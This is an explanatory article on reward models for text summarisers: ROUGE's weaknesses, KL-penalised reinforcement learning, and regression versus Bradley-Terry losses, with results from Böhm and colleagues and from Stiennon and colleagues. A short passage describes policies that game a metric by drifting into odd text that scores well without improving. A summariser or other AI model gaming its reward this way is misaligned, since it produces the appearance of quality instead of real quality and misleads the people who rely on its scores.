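# Learning reward functions for text summaries from human ratings and from pairwise comparisons

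## What is a reward for summaries, and why look beyond ROUGE?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source, while abstractive ones write new sentences. Most summarisers today are neural language models, which write a summary one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training such a model means adjusting it to increase some number, so its developers need a number that tracks how good a summary is.

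A reward for summaries gives one summary of one text a score, with higher scores for better summaries. In the late 2010s the usual choice was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Researchers can instead learn a reward by collecting readers' judgements of summaries and training a model to predict how a reader would judge a new one. Readers can either score a single summary or choose between two summaries of the same text.

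### Imitating reference summaries

A summariser can also learn without any reward, from datasets that pair each text with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote for some other purpose. In CNN/DailyMail, which has about 287,000 training articles, the references are the highlights from the news sites. In TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, they are the short versions that people added to their own posts.

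In supervised training the model reads the text $x$ and the beginning of the reference, then predicts the reference's next token. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{ml}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to every token the human writer used.

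That makes the model good at imitating reference summaries, which isn't quite the same as being good at summarising. Suppose the next word of the reference is "approved". The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to that word, so it is the same whether the rest went to "passed", which would have been fine, or to "rejected", which would have made the summary false. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and add that the model learns to imitate the bad references along with the good ones. Another problem is what Paulus and colleagues call exposure bias. During training the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own words, including its mistakes, so errors accumulate.

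### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

Reinforcement learning trains a summariser by trial and error instead of imitation. The summariser is called a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the possible summaries $y$ of a text $x$. Training repeatedly samples a summary from the policy, scores it with a reward function, and makes that summary more probable if the score was high and less probable if it was low.

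High compared with what? Paulus and colleagues used a second summary as the yardstick. For each article their model writes a sampled summary $y^s$ and a baseline $\hat{y}$, which it gets by taking the most probable token at every step. The loss is

$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

If the sample scores 0.45 and the baseline 0.40, the bracket equals −0.05, and lowering the loss raises the probability of the sample. If the scores are swapped, the same step lowers that probability. The reward function only has to return one number for a finished summary. This suits ROUGE, which counts whole words and so has no gradient for adjusting the model's parameters directly. Stiennon and colleagues used the same loop with a more elaborate update rule, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

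A policy that trains on the reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the summariser that supervised training produced. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the full objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

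The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over summaries sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy shifts towards summaries that are unlikely under the starting model.

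The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that shift. A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the best policy under this objective as a tilted version of the starting model. In symbols,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting model finds two summaries equally probable, and their rewards differ by 0.23. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main runs, the best policy is about 100 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring summary as the other. At $\beta = 0.5$, it is only about 1.6 times as likely. With a small $\beta$, even slight differences in reward, real or spurious, can therefore strongly affect what the summariser writes.

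According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward was learned. The second reason matters more here, because the reward is learned from only a limited range of text. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also recommends the penalty when the reward is noisy or wrong.

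### What ROUGE counts

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and three versions dominate:

- ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary and the reference share.
- ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that they share.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed.

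Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing by the length of the summary gives precision. For ROUGE-2, length means the number of word pairs. Papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The reference "the council approved the new budget" has six words and five pairs of neighbouring words. Every summary in the table also has six words, so each summary's recall, precision and F1 are equal.

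| Summary | True to the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council rejected the new budget | no | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| councillors passed a fresh spending plan | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| budget new the approved council the | gibberish | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The false summary differs from the reference in one word, so it loses one match in ROUGE-1 and two in ROUGE-2, because "rejected" belongs to two word pairs. The correct paraphrase shares no words with the reference and scores zero on every measure. Stemming, which strips endings so that "approves" matches "approved", would not make "passed" match "approved". The scrambled line shows that ROUGE-1 ignores word order, which is why people don't rely on it alone.

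These are toy sentences. A real fifty-word summary nearly always shares some names and many instances of "the" with its reference, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) treats a score of exactly 0 or 1 over a large dataset as a likely sign of a bug. The guide also gives a more realistic example, in which a factually wrong answer about the Apollo 11 mission scores well because it keeps the astronauts' names and most of the expected phrases. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, a related metric from machine translation, are also often criticized for giving valid paraphrases low scores, and *LLM-ReSum* (2026) repeats this criticism.

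More references would help. Suppose a second person had written "councillors passed the new spending plan". The paraphrase shares four of its six words with that sentence, and since ROUGE can take the best match among several references, its ROUGE-1 would rise from 0 to 0.67. The same summary can therefore score very differently depending on who wrote the reference. *References Matter* (2025) points out that people summarise the same text in very different ways, and that most datasets supply just one such summary.

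### Why researchers trained on ROUGE anyway

Researchers used ROUGE as a reward mostly because it was practical. Reinforcement learning needs a great many scores. Each main training run by Stiennon and colleagues went through a million sampled summaries, far more than any team could have people read. ROUGE is automatic, takes little compute, and gives the same score every time, and the references it needs come with the dataset. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the most widely used reward for summarisers trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers also compared systems by ROUGE, so training on it directly optimised the score they would publish. ROUGE is still common in evaluation. *References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found it in 79% of them.

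Böhm and colleagues distinguish two uses of a metric: ranking summarisers by their average scores over many texts (system level) and ranking several summaries of the same text (summary level). There was respectable evidence that ROUGE works well at system level, but it does poorly at summary level. This is a problem for training, because a policy gets its scores one summary at a time.

Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that summariser A scores 1 ROUGE point out of 100 higher than summariser B on average, but chance differences in wording shift the gap on any one article by a standard deviation of 10 points. When we average over the 11,490 test articles of CNN/DailyMail, that standard deviation shrinks to about 0.1 point, so A scores higher practically every time. On a single article, A scores higher only about 54% of the time if the chance differences follow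 a normal distribution.

Random error of this sort would mostly slow a policy's learning, since training also averages over many updates. Systematic error is worse because averaging doesn't remove it. If ROUGE regularly gives more credit to familiar wording than to correct content, a policy that maximises ROUGE will move towards familiar wording. Paulus and colleagues, who trained on ROUGE-L, warned that a system can game such a metric without becoming more readable or relevant. They therefore kept the supervised loss in a weighted sum with the reward loss, hoping it would keep the language natural.

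Böhm and colleagues draw a further distinction, which I think people often miss when they treat "metric" and "reward" as synonyms.

An evaluation metric has to rank summaries at every level of quality and work across different kinds of text. A reward can be specific to one task, and it mainly has to distinguish the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. A score that is a poor general metric can therefore still be a useful reward.

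### Asking people instead

People can judge a summary by rating it or by comparing it with another summary. A rating is a score for one summary on a fixed scale. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate accuracy from 1 to 7, with 1 for a summary that exactly contradicts its source. If the source reports that the council approved the budget, the summary "the council rejected the new budget" gets a 1 on that scale, but its ROUGE-1 score is 0.83.

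A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two summaries of the same text. In one Reddit post from the data of Stiennon and colleagues, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B mentions only that she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A is inaccurate, since she never expresses doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but misses most of the situation. Seven labellers each gave one answer, called a judgement, and four chose A while three chose B. The researchers picked this case because it is difficult, but it fairly represents the task, in which a labeller has to weigh accuracy against coverage and give a single answer.

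Turning such answers into a better summariser takes three steps. First, researchers collect summaries from several sources, such as the current policy, older versions of it and the reference summaries, and people judge them. Next, the researchers train a reward model, which takes a text and a summary and returns one number, to fit these judgements. Finally, they run the reinforcement-learning loop with the reward model in place of ROUGE and with the KL penalty included. They can then collect judgements on the new policy's summaries and repeat the steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes essentially the same pipeline for chat assistants, though he counts training the starting model as a separate step.

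The reward models of Böhm and colleagues and of Stiennon and colleagues can score any summary of any text without a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore use 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, although only 123,169 posts came with a reference summary that passed their filters. However, the reward is a model's prediction of what people would think of a summary, so researchers need to check it against the judgments of real people.

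Researchers use two measures for this check. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores, such as a reward model's and a reader's, order the same summaries. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons in which two judges, human or automatic, choose the same summary. Random guessing between two summaries gives 50%.

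## How is a reward model trained from ratings, and how from comparisons?

Reward models for ratings and for comparisons share one design. A language model that has already learned from a large body of text reads the source and the summary and turns them into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. A small added layer, the head, combines those numbers into one score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum,

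$$r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where training chooses the weights $\eta$. The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. What differs between the two kinds of label is the loss, the quantity that training lowers.

Böhm and colleagues froze the language model, an encoder called BERT, and trained only a head with one hidden layer. They had just 2,500 rated summaries, which is very little for adjusting a large network. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, so they processed longer articles in overlapping windows. Stiennon and colleagues instead took the summariser from supervised training, gave it a new head with random weights, and trained the combined model on comparisons. Their design has become the default. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,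 describes a head applied to the last token, by which point a left-to-right model has processed the whole text. Most developers go through the data only once, because a second pass tends to overfit.

### Fitting ratings

Suppose that a summary $y$ of a text $x$ has some quality $r(x,y)$, and that a reader's impression of it equals that quality plus random noise. A reader who gives a rating reports the impression itself, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread for every summary, the most likely qualities are those with the smallest squared errors. This leads to the regression loss,

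$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(s_i - r(x_i, y_i)\big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the human score of the $i$-th summary. A prediction of 3.5 for a summary with a rating of 4 adds 0.25 to the sum, while a prediction of 2 adds 4. The loss treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the people using the scale may not.

The ratings need some preparation before training because people use the same scale differently. Suppose two raters score summaries A, B and C of one article. The first gives 5, 4, 3 and the second gives 3, 2, 1. They agree on the order but differ by two points on every summary. A model that fits the raw scores does best by predicting 4, 3, 2, which is one point off every rating, so its loss can't fall below 1.

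This is harmless because the order stays the same. But when each summary has only one rater, the labels can reverse the order. If the strict rater scores A and the generous one scores B, the labels are 3 for A and 4 for B, and the model learns that B is better, even though both raters prefer A.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this in machine translation. They collected five-point ratings and pairwise choices for 800 translations from German into English. For the ratings they first standardised each rater's scores,

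$$z_k(y) = \frac{s_k(y) - m_k}{d_k},$$

where $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the mean and the standard deviation of all the scores that rater $k$ gave. They then averaged over raters and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. In the example the two means are 4 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.82, so each rater ends up with 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The final labels are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a model can now fit both raters with no error at all.

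When Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the real ratings, agreement between raters rose modestly, from 0.23 to 0.28 on Krippendorff's α (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Standardising works only if every rater saw a similar mix of summaries. If the second rater scored low because they were given poor summaries, not because they were strict, subtracting the mean erases a true difference in quality. A rater who gives every summary a 4 has a standard deviation of zero, so their ratings drop out.

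### Fitting comparisons

In a comparison the reader still forms an impression of each summary, but reports only which of the two is higher. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set up the problem this way in 1927, with Gaussian noise. The probability that the reader chooses $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two qualities, $s$ is the standard deviation of each impression, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution.

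Reward models nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of deriving it. One keeps Thurstone's set-up but replaces the Gaussian noise with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. An impression of a summary with quality $r$ is then below a value $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\,r-t})$.

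The reader picks $y_1$ when the impression of $y_2$ falls below that of $y_1$. To get the probability, take each possible value $t$ for the impression of $y_1$, multiply its density by the chance that the other impression is lower, and add up:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\,r_1-t}\exp(-e^{\,r_1-t})\,\exp(-e^{\,r_2-t})\,dt.$$

Substituting $u = e^{-t}$ turns this into an easy integral,

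$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_1}\exp\!\big(-(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})\,u\big)\,du = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function. So the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument about why a reader's noise might follow one curve or the other. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise tends towards a Gaussian, which the Thurstone model assumes. If it is the strongest of many stimuli, the noise often tends towards a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley–Terry. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for someone reading a summary, but it hardly matters, because the two models usually fit data about equally well. With suitably matched units, reward gaps of 1 and 3 give the higher-scoring summary a 73% and 95% chance of being preferred under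 Bradley–Terry, and 72% and 96% under Thurstone.

The noise can also come from differences between readers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula for readers who each have a fixed personal bias and would always give the same answer, so the randomness comes from which reader is assigned the pair. A preference probability of 73% can therefore mean that each reader would choose the summary 73% of the time, or that 73% of readers would always choose it. One judgement per pair isn't enough to tell which.

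Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the summary the reader chose and $y^-$ for the other, this means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries the scores 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a reader preferring the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the reader prefers the first and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the reader prefers the second.

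| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how much one training example changes the scores. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, so most of the learning comes from pairs that it orders incorrectly or scores almost equally.

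The generous and the strict rater both prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so their comparisons are identical. The difference in level between their ratings never enters the data, so the comparisons don't need standardising.

Their perfect agreement causes a different problem, though, because no set of scores is best. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an average loss of 0.25, scores of 20, 10 and 0 bring it practically to zero, and larger scores lower it further. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. Some disagreement is therefore needed to fix the size of the gaps. For the Reddit post about the wedding dress, with its four-to-three split, the best-fitting gap is $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. In practice, a reward model's scores seldom grow without limit, since the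 same weights have to serve thousands of texts and training stops early.

Reward modeling also gives the Bradley–Terry model far fewer comparisons per item than a sports league does. A league has few players and many matches. In the online chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use as their example, 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. A summary typically appears in only one. The shorter conference version of their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), points out that $N$ outputs then come with only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. Estimating a separate score for each summary also leaves no way to score one that nobody has compared.

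The language model under the head solves both problems. If the head is a weighted sum, the gap between two scores is $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)]$, so training amounts to logistic regression on differences between feature lists. If two summaries differ in how much of the source they cover, for example, comparing them also affects how the model scores coverage in every other summary. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network trained this way recovers that reward up to an additive constant.

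### A score without a zero

That additive constant deserves a closer look, because it marks a basic difference between the two losses. Take any reward model and add the same amount to the score of every summary of one text, with a possibly different amount for each text:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).$$

Adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all summaries of a text $x$ changes the regression loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss. If three summaries are labeled 4, 3 and 2 and the model predicts these labels exactly, adding 10 to each prediction raises the mean squared error from 0 to 100. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so $f(x)$ cancels. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 predict the same choice probabilities as scores of 11.2 and 10.2.

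Adding $f(x)$ to the reward does not change the best policy under the KL penalty. That policy weights each summary by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and the shift multiplies the weight of every summary of the same text by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Normalising the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels this common factor. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as lemmas that two rewards that differ only by some $f(x)$ imply the same preferences and the same best policy. They use this fact to train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

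Training a summariser does not require the absolute score level that ratings provide and comparisons lack, but other uses do. A score of 1.2 from a comparison-trained model is meaningful only relative to the scores of other summaries of the same text, so it does not show whether the summary is good. A rule such as "show the summary only if its score exceeds 1" would therefore use an arbitrary threshold, because the training data does not determine the absolute level of the scores.

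Developers fix the level of the reward by convention. After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the reference summaries average zero, which makes a positive score mean roughly "better than the average reference". But this sets a single constant for the whole dataset, while the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each text. The levels of different texts relative to each other therefore depend on what the network happens to carry over from one text to another.

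Comparing summaries of different texts would put their rewards on a common scale. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical obstacle to this, and argue that such pairs could be easier to judge because the gaps in quality tend to be larger. But it would be a strange task for a reader, who would have to decide which of two summaries better serves its own article.

### Turning ratings into pairs, and the cost of ties

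Ratings convert easily into comparisons, because the higher-rated of two summaries of the same text can be treated as the preferred one. Böhm and colleagues did this to train with both losses on a single set of ratings. An article with $N$ summaries gives $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so five summaries give 10 pairs and their 500 articles give up to 5,000.

Those 10 pairs all come from the ratings of five summaries, so they are not independent, and one misjudged rating affects four of them. Lambert describes the same problem with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, producing 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted. They avoided this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and averaging their losses.

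Conversion also brings back the problem of strict and generous raters if the two ratings in a pair come from different people. The strict rater's 3 for A and the generous rater's 4 for B become a win for B. It is therefore better to pair ratings by the same person, or to standardise and average them first.

Converting ratings to comparisons discards the size of the difference, since 5 against 2 and 5 against 4 both become a win. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of this information by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m)$. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. A model that scores these summaries 1.2 and 0.2 would then have a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, and would have to move the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much, and most developers reduce ratings to wins and losses.

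Converting comparisons into scores requires a model of how gaps in quality turn into choices. "A beat B" fits ratings of 5 and 1 as well as 2 and 1, and even a long record of wins doesn't determine scores without such a model. If readers prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap is 1.0 under Bradley–Terry and 0.61 under Thurstone's model when the difference between a reader's impressions of the two summaries has a standard deviation of 1. Neither number is on a five-point scale, and converting it to one would require some actual ratings as anchors.

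The losses also handle ties differently. When two summaries have the same rating, the regression loss pulls both scores towards that rating, and so towards each other. A tied pair adds nothing to the pairwise loss of Böhm and colleagues, because neither summary has the higher rating, so the model can score the two far apart without penalty.

How much this wastes depends on the scale. If each summary had one rater, and scores were independent and evenly spread, a third of all pairs would tie on a three-point scale and a fifth on a five-point scale. Böhm and colleagues used a three-point scale but averaged five raters' scores for each summary, which allows eleven different values and makes ties rarer.

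People who compare summaries directly can also find them equal. Kreutzer and colleagues offered their raters a "no preference" button. Such an answer can count as half a vote for each side, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal (0.69, against 0.81 when they differ by 1). No treatment of ties can recover whether the reader found both texts good or both bad, as Kreutzer and colleagues note. They add that pairwise labels have no counterpart to standardising, so a rater's personal habits stay in the data. For instance, if a reader always picks the longer summary, there is no mean rating to subtract to correct for this.

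### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and what training recovers when it fails

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every summary has one fixed quality and that the noise has the same distribution for all pairs and raters. The second assumption is false in most datasets, because some raters are more careful than others. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) relaxes this assumption by giving each rater a reliability, which is the probability that any given answer from that rater follows the Bradley–Terry model.

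A single quality per summary has a stronger consequence than it may seem. It makes the odds multiply. If readers prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, which is 86%. Real readers needn't oblige. Imagine three of them, who value coverage, accuracy and style respectively:

- The first ranks the summaries A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

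Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

Training returns scores even when no Bradley–Terry model fits the true preferences exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, taken over the pairs in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, where closeness depends on which pairs people compared.

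In the circular example, if the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with a gap of $\log 2$ each, and predicts that 80% of readers would prefer A to C. In fact two thirds prefer C, but the training loss would not show the error.

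More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets with known true preferences. The first follows the Bradley–Terry model. The second doesn't, but its closest Bradley–Terry match is the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target on both datasets. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second.

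They also give a condition that guarantees the model fits, which is that the winning and losing summaries for a given text are drawn independently from two separate sources. The score of a summary is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, a summary that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

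Pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser break this condition, for example when someone corrects a wrong name in a summary and labels the corrected version as better. Pukdee and colleagues name such pairs as a warning sign, but concede that the condition is hard to test on real text. The sign is not conclusive, because preferences from dependent pairs can still happen to fit.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward only has to put outputs in the right order, so the exact probabilities may not matter. For this they need only a much weaker assumption, that readers choose the better output at least half the time and do so more reliably as the gap in quality grows. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases of this assumption. Sun and colleagues also propose a method whose loss doesn't use pairs. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single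 output whether it won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds of a win as the reward.

This helps when the noise has the wrong shape, but not with the three readers above, for whom there is no right order to find. It is also too optimistic for a policy trained with a KL penalty. The order of the rewards is enough for someone who draws several summaries and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under the penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the rewards would keep their order but change the 100-to-1 ratio to about 10,000 to 1.

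## How well do learned rewards predict human judgements of summaries?

Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model for summarisation on human ratings in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues trained one on pairwise comparisons a year later. Both groups kept some human judgements out of training and used them to check their model's scores.

### Ratings of 2,500 news summaries

The ratings come from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) and cover 500 random articles from CNN/DailyMail. Each article has five summaries: the reference and the outputs of four neural summarisers, two of them by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers rated every summary −1, 0 or 1 for fluency, redundancy and overall quality. Böhm and colleagues averaged the five overall scores for each summary, which turned 12,500 judgements into 2,500 labels.

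They measured rank correlation with these averages, and also how well a metric identifies the best summaries, since a policy should learn to write those. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article. For example, three ratings of 1 and two of 0 average 0.6, which meets the rating threshold. Precision is the share of the metric's selections that are good by this definition, and recall is the share of all good summaries that the metric selects.

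| Score | Rank correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Similarity of BERT encodings to the reference | 0.312 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Best learned reward, regression loss | 0.487 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Best learned reward, pairwise loss | 0.505 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

About 40% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picks out were good by the readers' standard. Ties aside, at most 40% of all summaries can be good, so picking at random could do about as well. The learned rewards do clearly better.

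The metric in the third row helps to explain why. It uses BERT, the same encoder as the best learned rewards, to compare the meaning of a summary with that of the reference, yet it scores barely higher than ROUGE. Training on people's ratings therefore helped more than finding a better way to match the reference.

The choice of encoder still mattered, and it had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. With two older encoders built on fixed word vectors, the same kind of head reached rank correlations of only 0.31 to 0.35. Switching to BERT added 0.15 or more, while switching from the regression loss to the pairwise loss added 0.018. Böhm and colleagues also tried a simple formula that rewards similarity to the article and penalises repetition within the summary. Its highest correlation was 0.396, with a convolutional encoder, and it did worse with BERT.

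The pairwise loss gave the higher rank correlation for all six combinations of encoder and design, by between 0.007 and 0.059. Its advantage wasn't uniform, though:

- With the convolutional encoder and a trained head, the regression loss was ahead on ordinary (linear) correlation, precision and recall.
- With one version of the similarity formula, it was ahead on linear correlation, 0.393 against 0.374.
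- For an older model that used hand-made features, it was ahead on every measure, although that model's rank correlation was below 0.18 with either loss.

The authors report that their best model is significantly better than the other designs, but this comparison does not include the same BERT model trained with the regression loss.

Nobody in this study compared two summaries. The pairs came from the ratings, so both losses used the same 12,500 judgements, including the same mistakes. The results suggest that someone who already has ratings, and wants a model that orders summaries well, can do slightly better by training on the order of the ratings than on their values. The experiment didn't test whether the workers would have given better labels if asked to choose between summaries.

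One plausible reason for the small gain is that the regression loss also requires the model to predict how ratings vary between articles. If all five summaries of a dull article get low ratings, the model has to predict those low ratings, while under the pairwise loss it only has to learn the differences between the summaries.

### Comparisons of Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The public release is larger because it includes comparisons for evaluation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of the whole release, counts 92,842 comparisons in the training split and 84,625 in the validation splits after removing duplicates. The summaries come from 81 sources, counting each model version and setting separately.

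The team put much more effort into selecting and training its labellers than into enlarging the dataset. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, and the learned reward had reproduced the labellers' preferences. This time the researchers first made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements. They then hired freelancers by the hour and gave them paid training, which showed them, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The labellers had a shared chat room and received regular feedback throughout the project.

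Labellers first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post wouldn't notice. They then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred.

On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). The margins overlap, so labellers matched researchers about as often as researchers matched one another, which suggests that the labellers' training worked. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. When researchers discussed a pair, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement came from one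 reader noticing something the other had missed.

To test how well automatic scores predict these choices, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries written by the same model. This excludes the easy cases, in which one summary comes from a strong summariser and the other from a weak one. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge and a labeller chose the same summary.

| Judge | Reddit, small supervised model | Reddit, large supervised model | Reddit, large model trained on the reward | News, large supervised model |
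|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 66.9 |
| Larger reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| The longer summary wins | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |

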